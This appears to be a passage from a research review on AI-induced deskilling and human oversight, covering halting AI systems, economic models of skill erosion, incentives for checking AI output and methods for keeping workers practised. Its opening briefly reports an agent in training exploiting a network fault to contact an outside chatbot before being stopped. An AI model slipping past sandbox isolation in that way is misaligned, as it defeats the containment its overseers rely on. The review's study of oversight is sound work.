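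The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job kept running for about another two and a half hours, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent blocks.

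Stopping was enough here because training could wait. If an AI handled a company's customer support, a halt would stop its replies within seconds, but customers would keep writing, and someone or something else would have to answer them. A second copy of the same model might be useless as a backup, because a safety problem serious enough to stop one copy would probably be a reason to stop them all.

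### Work beyond human skill

Practice can't keep people able to take over a machine's work at the same standard if no person could ever reach that standard. Suppose an AI runs a city's electricity supply more efficiently than any team of engineers could, however long they trained. If the AI fails, nobody can match its efficiency, so taking back control has to mean something less than restoring the same performance.

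The engineers might return to the old way of running the supply, at higher cost and with more power stations on standby. They would need to have practised the old method and kept the old equipment working. But they could not go back if the city had closed the power stations that the AI made unnecessary. Bainbridge's reasoning about plants that no operator could rescue implies that a city should not become dependent on the AI if it could not accept such a failure.

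People might instead keep control by setting the AI's goals and checking its work. Margondai and colleagues think handing over work does not obviously weaken people's ability to decide what they want, but they expect the ability to check results to fade without practice. Checking can be easier than doing the work. For example, a passenger who couldn't write a train timetable can still spot two trains booked onto the same platform at the same time. But a plan whose effects will take years to appear is much harder to check.

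AI can help with the checking, though results so far are mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debates between capable models raised the accuracy of weaker judges, who lacked information the debaters had, from 60% to 88%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that the gains shrank or vanished in other settings. People who need an AI's help to check work also lose the ability to check it if the same failure disables both that AI and the one doing the work.

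The remaining option is to limit the AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) recounts their argument that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if it had exactly the aims its makers intended. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

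This contradicts performance-based allocation because it gives up output that a more capable machine could have produced. Such a limit would also have to account for deskilling. If people become worse at doing or checking the work unaided, the gap between them and the AI widens even if the AI stays the same.

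## Mathematical models of output now against skill later

When an employer hands a task to AI, output rises at once, while any loss of skill builds up over months or years. No experiment has run long enough to measure both, so economists and other theorists have written equations for how output depends on skill and how skill changes with practice. They then work out what employers and workers would do if the equations were right.

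A model shows what follows from its assumptions. It can reveal consequences that are easy to miss in a verbal argument and show which unknown quantities matter most to the results, but it cannot establish that the assumptions are true. As evidence that people lose skill when they rely on AI, the theorists mostly cite the short trials and the Polish colonoscopy study, so the doubts about that evidence also apply to the models.

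### Why a well-informed manager might accept lower output

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, imagine a manager who decides what share u of a worker's job to give to AI. They define the worker's skill, S, as what the worker produces alone. With AI, the worker's output is:

output = (1 − u)S + (a + bS − du)u

The first part is the work the person still does. In the second part, a is the benefit any user gets from the AI, and b is how much the user's skill adds to it. The term du makes each further increase in AI use less valuable than the last, because people hand over the easiest tasks first.

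Skill changes according to a second equation:

change in skill per year = k[(1 − u)M − S]

Here M is the most skill the worker could reach, and k is the rate at which skill grows with practice and fades without it. If AI use stays constant, skill settles at (1 − u)M, so someone who leaves half the job to AI ends up with half their potential skill.

The simplest case is an AI that helps people of every skill level equally, which means b = 1. Output is then S + au − du². The manager gives less weight to output the further off it is, at a discount rate r, and does best by choosing:

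u = [a − kM/(r + k)] / 2d

The amount subtracted from a is the present value of the skill that a little more AI use would destroy. It is smaller when the manager is impatient and cares less about later losses, or when skill fades slowly.

Suppose that the maximum skill is 1, the learning rate is 0.3 a year, the discount rate is 0.1, the diminishing-returns parameter d is 1 and the AI benefit a is 1. The loss from reduced skill is then 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and the manager gives the AI 0.125 of the work. Output jumps from 1.00 to 1.11. As the worker's skill gradually falls to 0.875, output falls too, dropping below 1.00 after about seven years and settling near 0.98, which is less than the worker would have produced without the AI.

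The manager can foresee all this and still adopt AI. With later years discounted at a rate of 0.1, total output is worth 10.16 with AI and 10.00 without it, because seven years of higher output outweigh a small permanent loss that begins later.

The next table repeats the calculation for other values of the AI benefit, with everything else unchanged.

| AI benefit (a) | Share of work given to AI | Output at first | Long-run output with AI | Long-run output if the AI is switched off |
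|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | 0.125 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2.00 | 0.625 | 1.86 | 1.23 | 0.38 |
| 2.75 | 1 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 0 |

The manager adopts the AI if its benefit exceeds kM/(r + k), which is 0.75. If the benefit is between 0.75 and 1.25, which is (2r + k)M/(r + k), long-run output is lower than it would have been without AI. Above 1.25, output is permanently higher, and from 2.75 the AI does all the work.

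Caosun and Aral judge each case by output with the AI working, and in their model it always works. The last column shows how much the worker could produce without it. With a benefit of 2, long-run output is 23% higher than it would be without AI, so they would count the adoption as a success, but in an outage the worker could do little more than a third of the original work. Even in the first example, long-run output falls by less than 2% while unaided output falls by 12.5%. An employer who tracked only output would barely notice the change, though it would matter a great deal if the worker had to take over from the AI.

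### When the worker ends up worse off

Workers who chose how much to use AI, and how much weight to give the future, would not be worse off by their own judgment, because they could have refused to use it. The harm arises when someone else makes the choice and cares less about the future. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap. A manager who stays in the job only briefly may benefit from the extra output, while the worker is left less skilled for the rest of their career.

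In the first example, a manager who expects to stay about three years would have a discount rate of 0.33 and give the AI 0.26 of the work. Output would start at 1.19 and settle at 0.93. A worker with the original discount rate of 0.1 would value that stream of output at 9.97, slightly less than the 10.00 from never adopting AI. A manager who ignored skill altogether would give the AI half the work. Output would start at 1.25 and settle at 0.75, and the worker would value that stream at 8.75.

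Caosun and Aral argue that awareness of skill erosion does not prevent it, because a fully informed manager still adopts AI. They are right, but awareness prevents most of the harm in this example. The worker loses 0.3% under the informed three-year manager and 12.5% under the manager who ignores skill. The worker may lose more if the skill also helps them find other jobs, because the manager has no reason to count that benefit.

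Workers can also be short-sighted. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) assumes that people choose how much effort to make without considering its effect on their later skill. More help from AI then leads people to try less, which lowers their skill, and in some conditions the loss of skill outweighs the help. In the model, better AI can also lower productivity without any loss of skill. If the AI produces better work but fails just as often, people may cut their effort so much that the losses from failures exceed the gains from better work.

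### When AI helps some workers more than others

If skill adds a lot to the benefit of AI (b above 1), skilled workers use it most. Heavy use reduces their skill, which makes the AI less useful to them, so they use it less and recover some of the skill. In the model, workers who start at different skill levels end up at the same level.

If b is below 1, beginners gain most from the AI and use it most, so they get the least practice. If this effect is strong enough, workers split permanently into two groups. In one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, the maximum skill is 5 and takes about a decade to build. Workers who start below 1.67 lose all their skill, and those who start above it reach the maximum. If the manager is slightly less patient, the dividing line rises, so a junior worker close to it could end up with no skill instead of becoming an expert.

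Caosun and Aral's model applies to never-skilling as much as to deskilling. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, new and less skilled support agents gained most from AI, and in the model such a pattern can leave beginners dependent on it. But those agents kept some of their gains when the AI was down. The model cannot produce that result because it assumes that AI use always reduces skill. Caosun and Aral acknowledge this and say their results apply where AI replaces mental work instead of helping people learn. The model is therefore more relevant to a tool that writes the reply than to one that suggests a reply for the agent to consider.

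### How much work has to pass through a person

Singh and colleagues add the possibility of failure and make it central to their model, which separates the AI's capability from its reliability. The AI works with a certain capability most of the time, but with probability π it fails and the worker has to do the task alone. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker. If the worker is less capable than the AI, more involvement lowers output now and raises the worker's skill later.

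Skill erodes at a rate γ on work that the AI does alone. On work that passes through the worker, they learn at a rate φ multiplied by π, because Singh and colleagues assume that people learn from having to deal with failures. If h is the share of work that passes through the worker, learning balances erosion when hφπ = (1 − h)γ. Solving for h gives the share needed to hold skill steady:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

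Singh and colleagues use γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5 in their illustrations. With those values, the share rises as the AI gets more reliable.

| How often the AI fails (π) | Share of work needed to hold skill steady |
|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 1% | 98% |

This quantifies Bainbridge's argument that the rarer failures are, the less practice the operator gets from them. But people need not do 98% of the work by hand, because the share can include careful review, checking and cases that the AI passes to the worker.

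It is also hard to judge from the model how much involving people reduces output. Suppose an AI gets 90% of tasks right, a worker alone would get 60% right, and 92% of the work passes through that worker. Output falls by 1.5% if the worker has little influence on the result, and by 15% if that influence is ten times as strong. Singh and colleagues use both strengths in different illustrations.

The table depends even more on the assumption about how people learn. A radiologist can learn by reading a scan and then seeing the AI's correct answer, without waiting for the AI to fail. Singh and colleagues test several alternatives, including one in which people learn from working alongside a functioning AI. Under that assumption, the formula becomes γ/(φ + γ), and the share is 37.5% however reliable the AI is. An employer would therefore need to know how staff learn before using the formula to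 set a quota.

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) applies the formula to particular occupations. The result is 92% for radiology, assuming the AI fails 10% of the time, and 75% for software development, assuming it fails 30% of the time. Singh and colleagues' illustrative rates would give 86% and 67%. Bauer chose rates to fit published evidence, including the Polish colonoscopy study, but did not estimate them from records of workers' skill. The percentages therefore show what the formula implies for plausible numbers and are not findings about radiologists or programmers.

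### Which workers a firm keeps in practice

A firm may not pay for the practice its workers need to preserve their skill. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm whose workers cannot leave wants them only as a fallback. It sets a target level of skill and gives workers below it just enough practice to reach it. The least skilled workers get the most practice, because they have the most to learn and the firm pays them less. Workers slightly above the target get just enough practice to keep them from falling below it, and workers whose skill would stay above it without practice get none.

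The worker skill a firm aims for can be low. In one illustration, the AI's capability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its failure rate falls from 45% to 35%, and the firm aims for a worker skill of about 0.25. Workers below about 0.22 have all their work routed through them, and those above 0.29 have none. The firm ends up with many mediocre substitutes because, in the model, each worker has to cover their own tasks when the AI fails, without help from others. A real firm could keep a few experts to handle the hardest failures for everyone, which the model leaves out.

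As the AI becomes more reliable, people need to do a larger share of the work to preserve their skill, but the firm chooses to give them a smaller one. If the other values in that illustration stay the same and the failure rate is constant, the firm gives people no practice once the AI fails less than about 14% of the time. At a failure rate of 5%, people would have to do 92% of the work to hold their skill steady, and the firm would assign them none.

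This result assumes that a failure costs only the revenue from the tasks that go undone. Many failures do much more damage, such as a hospital patient's death or a payroll error that affects thousands of people. With the same values, a failed task would have to cost at least three times its ordinary revenue before the firm paid for practice at a failure rate of 5%, and at least 17 times at a rate of 1%. Urgent hospital diagnoses could easily exceed those thresholds, while advertisements written with AI probably could not. The firm in the model also looks only one period ahead, and a longer view would make practice more attractive.

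A firm has another reason to offer practice when workers can change jobs. Singh and colleagues assume that wages are standard across firms, so a firm attracts people by offering work that builds their skill. This motive favours workers whose skill is just below the AI's, because involving them reduces output only slightly and the labour market pays well for any skill they add. Job mobility can therefore shift practice from the least skilled workers to the most skilled.

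But a worker who can leave may take the skill to a competitor. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms invest less than they would if nobody could leave. Two identical firms can also end up with one training workers and the other hiring them later. In Singh and colleagues' example, the firm that trains earns 7.47 per worker and the one that doesn't earns 7.73. This shows that free-riding is possible, but the AI in the example fails 72% of the time at first, so it isn't evidence that free-riding is likely with today's systems.

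Without worker mobility, the AI's future capability doesn't affect how much practice a firm offers, because the firm needs people only when the AI is down. When workers are mobile, firms offer more practice as that capability increases, because workers have more to learn from a better system. Greater reliability can raise or lower the amount of practice, which in one illustration peaks when the AI fails about half the time.

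All this requires employers to see how skilled a worker is, which AI may make harder. Bauer points out that a client who receives excellent work cannot tell whether the professional could have caught the AI's mistakes. He cites Galdin and Silbert's (2025) study of an online labour market, where written applications almost stopped predicting who would complete a job once applicants had language models. If employers can't recognise unaided skill, they will not pay for it, and workers have less reason to choose jobs that build it.

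Bauer suggests that firms could show their skill by accepting liability for errors. A firm whose staff can rescue the work when AI fails expects to pay less in damages, so it can afford to accept more liability. This works only if clients can prove fault and courts enforce the promise, and Bauer finds that contract law often limits such promises. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm, which gives him some commercial interest in the subject. Even where accepting liability does show skill, someone still has to pay for the practice that produces it.

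### Paying people to stay alert

Skilled people still have to make the effort to check an AI's work. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a model by Gérard Cachon and Hamsa Bastani, who also worked on the Turkish classroom trial. In the model, motivating people to check an AI becomes more expensive as its errors become rarer. A firm may then rationally prefer a less reliable AI, put off adopting a better one, or stop checking and accept occasional failures.

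Suppose a firm pays a worker a bonus for each correct result. Checking an item takes effort that the worker values at $1, and it always catches any error. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 1%, the bonus has to be at least $100, and at 0.1%, at least $1,000. The firm pays this bonus on every correct item, including the great majority that the AI got right anyway.

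*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends this result to other ways of paying. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct results, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More complex schemes that pay only for accuracy can slow this growth but cannot stop it. Spot-checking a random sample does not solve the problem either, because most items will be correct whether or not anyone checked them.

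Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying workers a bonus for catching them. If 5% of the items contain a planted error, a $20 bonus makes checking each item worth an expected $1 to the worker, however accurate the AI is. The firm then pays about $1 an item instead of $100. It needs test cases that have known answers and that workers cannot tell from ordinary ones, as well as a reliable way to stop the planted errors from reaching customers.

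It also helps if people know where the AI tends to go wrong, as Bastani and Cachon recommend. Suppose an AI with a 1% error rate makes all its mistakes in a recognisable tenth of the cases. Within that tenth the error rate is 10%, so a $10 bonus is enough, and the firm pays it on a tenth of the items. The average cost again falls from $100 an item to about $1.

Experiments support the assumption that people respond to the AI's apparent accuracy. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people reduced their effort when an AI's prediction was confident. The researchers calculated that the best arrangement was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Motivation can also become a problem in work other than checking. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao,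 2025) argues that better AI can raise the pay needed to motivate finance workers, because an investment is more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

These models assume that enough pay will keep people alert, but Bainbridge doubted that even highly motivated people could watch an uneventful display for long. Yin and colleagues also assume that someone making a full effort catches every error. A worker who has lost the relevant skill may check carefully and still miss one, so a bonus can make workers more attentive without restoring their ability to take over.

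### When a whole population relies on AI

Returning to work without AI may be harder for a profession than for a single worker, because people learn from one another what works. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models people who copy more successful peers, and who gain skill when they work without AI but lose it when they use AI. In one set of conditions, adoption jumped to a high level when the benefit of AI reached about 0.925, where 1 is the value of an expert's work. Adoption did not drop back until the benefit had fallen to about 0.325.

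In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) used a similar model to find what sets those two thresholds. Someone working without AI earns an amount equal to their skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, and an AI user earns a fixed amount. From time to time, each person looks at another and may copy their choice of whether to use AI, more often if the other person earns more. People do not work out what they themselves would earn after switching, so an AI user may copy an expert who works without AI, even though the AI user would start with their own eroded skill.

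If everyone is an expert, a lone AI user earns more than the others only when the benefit of AI is above 1, so that is the threshold for adoption. Going back is harder because the first person to give up AI has almost no skill, relearns it gradually, and may return to AI before getting far. The population returns to independent work only if each such person wins over more than one AI user, on average, before returning to AI. Lambiotte proves that this happens when the person's skill, averaged over the time they work without AI, is greater than the benefit of AI. In the base case, the benefit has to fall below about 0.32 for the population to return.

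If an AI is worth between 0.32 and 1, both situations can last. At 0.6, for example, experts will not adopt it, but a population that already depends on it will not give it up, even though everyone would eventually earn 1 by working alone.

The speed of forgetting affects neither threshold, because experts have full skill however fast they would lose it, and the first people to return have already lost theirs. Returning depends instead on how fast people relearn. Doubling that rate raises the lower threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so a smaller fall in the AI's benefit is enough to bring people back.

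Faster forgetting does make it easier to become trapped. Lambiotte simulated a population that mostly worked alone, with a few people switching at random, and temporarily raised the AI's benefit from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. If the boost lasted 15 time units, every simulated population went back to working alone, and if it lasted 17, none did. Seventeen units is about four months if people reconsider their use of AI once a week. When skill eroded four times as fast, a boost lasting about 11 units was enough to prevent the return to working alone.

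Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can also end up in opposite states. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70% of people used AI and the average skill was 0.6. Everyone eventually gave up AI when most of the people working alone were skilled, but everyone came to rely on it when AI users held most of the skill. A given amount of skill had about three times as much influence when held by someone working alone, because others could see it and it was not fading. A profession that measured only its average skill could therefore miss an approaching lock-in.

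The threshold of 0.32 depends on how quickly people relearn compared with how often they reconsider. The base case assumes fast relearning, about five weeks if people reconsider weekly. If they still reconsidered weekly but relearned at Caosun and Aral's rate of 0.3 a year, the threshold would fall to about 0.01, and they would almost never go back. At the same relearning rate, reconsidering once a year would put the threshold at about 0.4. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model against data, so 0.32 is not a reliable prediction of when programmers or doctors will stop using AI.

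Other conditions can make it easier to return to working alone. In both population models, AI-assisted work may lose value as more people produce it, because it looks alike. If this effect is strong enough, it removes the lock-in and leaves a mixture of AI users and people working alone. It probably matters more for advertising than for radiology, where a correct diagnosis is worth just as much if other hospitals use the same AI. Frigerio and colleagues also allow for a minimum level of skill that people never lose. In the simplest version of their model, if that minimum were half of an expert's skill, people would return to working alone once the AI's benefit fell below 0.5.

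Both models also assume that individuals make every decision. This assumption fits freelancers and students better than hospital staff, whose managers can pay for retraining and order them to work without AI. Such an order could restore unaided work even if nobody chose it by imitating others, though the staff would still need time to relearn.

### Rates that nobody has measured

The theorists chose most of their learning and forgetting rates for illustration, and these rates vary widely. At Caosun and Aral's rate of 0.3 a year, someone who stops using AI recovers half of their lost skill in about 2.3 years. Frigerio and colleagues cite research estimating that people lose half of an unused cognitive skill in weeks to months. The hospital studies do not establish which rate is right. At a rate of 0.3, a doctor who used AI half the time would lose about 4% of their skill in three months, but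 detection fell by about a fifth at the Polish centres and did not fall in three years at the Japanese centre.

The advice depends on how fast skill is gained or lost. If half of a skill came or went in three months instead of 2.3 years, the well-informed manager in the first example would give the AI less than 2% of the work instead of 12.5%. Fast erosion would be less of a danger to employers who know about it, because long-run losses would occur only if the AI's benefit was between about 0.97 and 1.03, instead of between 0.75 and 1.25. A manager who ignored skill would be in more danger, since he or she would still hand over half the work and output would drop below its original level after three months instead of 2.3 years.

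The models also differ on who loses skill fastest. Caosun and Aral assume the loss is proportional to the skill a person has, so experts lose the most. Singh and colleagues assume it is proportional to the gap between the person and the AI, so beginners lose the most and anyone better than the AI loses nothing, even without practice. It is doubtful that people better than the AI lose nothing, because the pilots' hand-flying depended on recent landings. An employer deciding whether to protect the skills of senior or junior staff would get opposite answers from the two models.

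In all these models, the value of skill follows a fixed rule, but it could change a great deal. It might fall as AI improves, until employers no longer care whether anyone can do the work by hand. It might rise if many firms let the same skill fade and then lost the same AI service at the same time, because the few people who could still do the work would be worth far more than their usual wage. Caosun and Aral note that widespread erosion would change a skill's scarcity value, and that no single firm has an incentive to prevent that erosion. They leave this effect out of their calculations, so an employer who relied on those calculations could keep too few people practised to cope with a failure that affected everyone.

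Employers could measure some of the missing rates. Caosun and Aral propose randomly varying how heavily one firm's staff use AI, and testing their unaided performance at the start and every six months. If the firm then took the AI away from some of the heavy users and kept testing them, it would also find out how fast people relearn, which determines whether Lambiotte's population can go back.

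## Ways of dividing work that keep people practised

Employers have to divide work before anyone has measured how fast their staff lose skill. Several methods could help people stay able to take over, though each would reduce output somewhat. Researchers have tested a few of these methods but have seldom checked how well people work after the machine is removed.

### Moving tasks back and forth

Adaptive automation shifts tasks between person and machine during the work, as conditions change. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the idea to a 1970s US Air Force project on AI for cockpits. The researchers found that pilot and computer sometimes chose sensible but conflicting actions, and that either could often do a task acceptably. They began to ask why each task should be permanently assigned to either the pilot or the computer. Inagaki adds that someone who is normally better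 than the machine may not be when tired or rushed.

The person can choose when to shift work to or from the system, or the system can shift it when it detects poor performance, a heavy workload or physical signs of strain. Most designs aim to relieve a busy person. To keep people practised, the system also has to hand work back when they are coping well.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a temporary return to manual work. Over three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while automation monitored the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, people took it over only if they had been missing too many automation failures. In the comparison groups, the engine task stayed automated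 throughout.

All the groups were poor at detecting automation failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that were then given the task back detected significantly more failures after their manual spell. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, puts the improvement at about 66%. The manual spell took up only 11% of the 90 minutes, but the experiment followed its effect for just the remaining 40. The result shows that manual work can restore attention, but not that it preserves skill, because the participants were not professionals and had no time to lose a skill. It also doesn't show that people recover well from the failures they detect.

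O'Hara and Higgins found no other direct test of whether adaptive automation helps people manage failures. Their definition of adaptive automation excludes shifts on a fixed schedule, because nothing about the person or the system triggers them. The results from the group that took over the engine task at a set time are therefore better evidence for scheduled practice than for adaptive automation. Both groups improved, so the manual work itself may matter more than its timing.

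Frequent switching can also cause problems. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues (2007) in which students played Tetris with and without an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Switching disrupted their play whether the aid was turned on or off. In another experiment, with simulated ground vehicles, switching harmed performance when people were already busy. People can also lose track of which tasks are theirs, as the pilots did at San Francisco. A system that switches whenever a measurement crosses a threshold may switch back and forth repeatedly, and the research gives designers little guidance on how long each arrangement should last.

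People generally prefer to decide for themselves when the level of automation changes. In a study by Kidwell and colleagues (2012), students supervising simulated vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they made these decisions, although their workload rose. But people who can choose when to work by hand may never do so, and their skills may then fade. O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation usually improved performance while it was working, but most studies used students and much simplified tasks.

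### Reserving work for practice

An employer can avoid the problem of triggers by scheduling practice in advance. A pilot might fly some approaches by hand, a programmer might work one morning a week without AI, and a control-room crew might rehearse failures in a simulator. This helps people keep the skill they need to take over, and rehearsals can also preserve their ability to notice and understand problems.

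Most of the evidence for practising on live work is that pilots with more recent landings flew more precisely. The researchers in those studies did not randomly assign pilots to more or less hand-flying. At the radiotherapy centres, some staff made one plan a week without AI, but the researchers did not test whether this kept them faster or more accurate than their colleagues.

*Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from RASG-PA, an air safety group for the Americas, reports a survey of professional opinion by the airlines' trade association. The 5,650 respondents broadly agreed that pilots can lose manual skills without regular practice and should be able to fly by hand when conditions permit. The survey did not test anyone's flying.

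When people practise on live work, the results are worse by however much better the machine would have done. Employers can reduce the harm by choosing quiet periods and cases where a mistake is easy to correct. But people who practise only on easy cases may still struggle with hard ones, such as the busy missed approach that troubled the 747 pilots.

Simulators are safer for practising hard cases and rare failures. O'Hara and Higgins conclude that experiencing automation failures in a simulator helps operators handle real ones. Yet practice with puzzling instrument readings did not seem to help the 747 pilots, perhaps because it covered only a few familiar failures. A useful programme would vary the failures and sometimes start drills without warning.

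### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another method is to have people record their own judgment before the AI's answer appears. They still practise diagnosis, and when the two answers disagree, they know that one is wrong. The employer can also use the recorded judgments to track how well people perform without the AI. This method requires a full human judgment on every case, which removes most of the time the AI would have saved. An employer could keep more of that saving by using the method on only a sample of cases.

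PRAIM's alerts followed a similar order in German breast screening, but the study did not test how well radiologists read without AI. Other studies offer some evidence that thinking before using AI helps people later. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which students had to generate ideas before consulting a language model. They had no immediate advantage but gained the most on a later task without AI. In another study, people who had enough time and started their work without AI thought more critically and remembered more. Neither study shows whether a radiologist or an accountant would keep a skill for years by working this way.

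Kewenig and colleagues tested a lighter version, in which people made decisions about the work before the AI wrote anything. They asked 297 knowledge workers to write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, one group used controls that prompted them to set goals and break the task into parts. This group wrote better briefs than the other group, both with the controls and on the second brief, when the controls were gone. There was also some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later.

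Both groups still had AI for the second brief, so the experiment shows that people learned to direct it better but doesn't test whether they could write better alone. The group with the controls also found the AI less helpful and more demanding, so an employer who asked staff which version they preferred might drop the one that improved their work.

People may also answer carelessly at first if they know the AI's answer will follow. Scoring their first answers would discourage this. If the person and the AI disagree, a second person can settle the case, so the result doesn't depend on the first person correctly weighing the AI's answer against their own.

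### Leaving the choice of action to people

An employer can also limit AI to gathering and analysing information while people choose what to do. The pooled simulator experiments gave some support for this, because people's performance when taking over fell most when the automation also selected actions. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in simulated air traffic control. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had been using less automation resolved it faster than those who had been using more.

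It is less clear how much of the work the AI should do. O'Hara and Higgins describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2001) in which students managed faults with an automated aid. At its lowest level, the aid guided students in finding the fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, and at the highest it also carried them out unless the student objected within 45 seconds. The aid failed in 10% of the trials, and students coped with these failures more consistently at the lowest level than at the other two. Leaving people the final choice therefore did not fully protect them from the aid's failures when the aid made the diagnosis.

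Manzey and colleagues (2008) found some loss of manual control skill in a similar simulation, but only at the highest level of automation, where the system carried out the actions. People followed wrong advice in about half of the possible cases at every level. Together, the two experiments suggest that choosing and carrying out actions helps people keep their control skill, but that they have to do some of the diagnosis themselves to stay skilled at it.

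This method's drawbacks are greatest when the machine chooses better than people or there is little time. Inagaki gives the example of a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. When a warning sounded that they were close to the ground, the pilots immediately applied full thrust but did not retract the speed brakes they had extended earlier. An automatic system that retracted the brakes could have prevented the crash. A rule that people must choose every action would have prohibited that system.

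### Staged access for trainees

With staged access, trainees work unaided at first and get more help from AI as they pass tests taken without it. This protects against never-skilling, but trainees produce less in the meantime and need more of their supervisors' time. Another version starts with a lot of help and gradually withdraws it. Beginners then produce useful work sooner, but they may copy answers.

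An experiment by Ryser (2003), which O'Hara and Higgins also describe, suggests that trainees should not spend all their time at one level of automation. Trainee operators ran a simulated chemical plant under mostly manual control, high automation, or varying levels of automation. Those who had varying levels understood the role of automation best. This result is about understanding, so it does not show which group would have run the plant best by hand.

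Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, argue that rules for a whole year group of medical trainees don't account for the choices each trainee makes from task to task. They give the example of a junior doctor whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. They want trainees to learn to judge which tasks to hand over to AI.

Trainees may not be able to judge this reliably, though. The paper cites a study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their own performance. It would be safer for a supervisor to widen access based on a test taken without AI. *AI as Teammate* makes testable predictions but reports no trial of staged access. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the Turkish classrooms, where a chatbot that gave hints avoided the loss of learning that an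 open chatbot caused.

### Proposals for AI agents

AI agents can divide a large job and assign the parts to other agents or to people. An agent that assigns each part by cost or performance will leave people with the rare, difficult cases, which is the problem Bainbridge described. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests that such a system should occasionally give people tasks to maintain their skills, even when this is somewhat less efficient. The system could also require experts to explain their judgments or list in advance how a plan might fail.

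For junior staff, the system would track each person's progress and assign tasks slightly beyond what they can already do. An AI would supply templates or partial solutions at first and gradually withdraw them. Tomašev and colleagues also warn against asking people to approve too many steps, because they may start approving everything automatically. They would let routine work pass and demand more thought when the uncertainty or the stakes are high.

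The proposal does not settle the hardest details, including how many tasks to reserve for people and how to measure the skill those tasks are meant to preserve. An agent can assign suitable practice only if it has information on what people can do unaided, so someone would have to test them regularly. The paper includes no experiment on whether the method works.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents regularly save the state of their work so that another agent can replace them halfway through. A person taking over late could use the same record instead of reconstructing what had gone wrong, which could help even if nobody's skill improves.

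Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, leave the allocation to the worker, who sorts each task into one of four zones before using AI.

| Zone | What the person can do | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Cannot do the task, even with an expert's help | AI does it |
| Complement | Can do it alone and check the result | The person may hand it to AI and review the output |
| Aid | Can do part of it | AI helps the person do the rest |
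| Non-negotiable | Can do part of it, but it needs human judgment or accountability | A human expert helps instead of AI |

As people learn, a task should move from the Substitute zone to Aid and then to Complement. Deskilling moves it back from Complement to Aid. Tsim and Gutoreva recognise that working in the Complement zone can cause deskilling, because experts who keep handing over work they know well stop practising it. They suggest regular checkpoints at which people compare their own reasoning with the AI's, and a limit on how much time a project spends in the Substitute zone. But that limit would not stop experts from handing over everything in the Complement zone.

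In the Substitute zone, the person can neither check the AI nor replace it, so this zone needs another fallback from the start. Tsim and Gutoreva also acknowledge that beginners may misjudge what they know and that the method does not suit fast-changing situations. Like *Intelligent AI Delegation*, SCAN is a proposal and includes no test of how it affects people's performance without AI.

### What the rules require

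Aviation has the most developed guidance on keeping people practised, though much of it is voluntary, including the two FAA documents described here. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued a safety alert (2022) asking airlines to reinforce its advice on manual flying in training and proficiency checks. The alert lists Casner and colleagues' 747 study as related reading. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that every pilot be fully able to fly the aircraft by hand and that airlines identify suitable opportunities to do so on ordinary flights.

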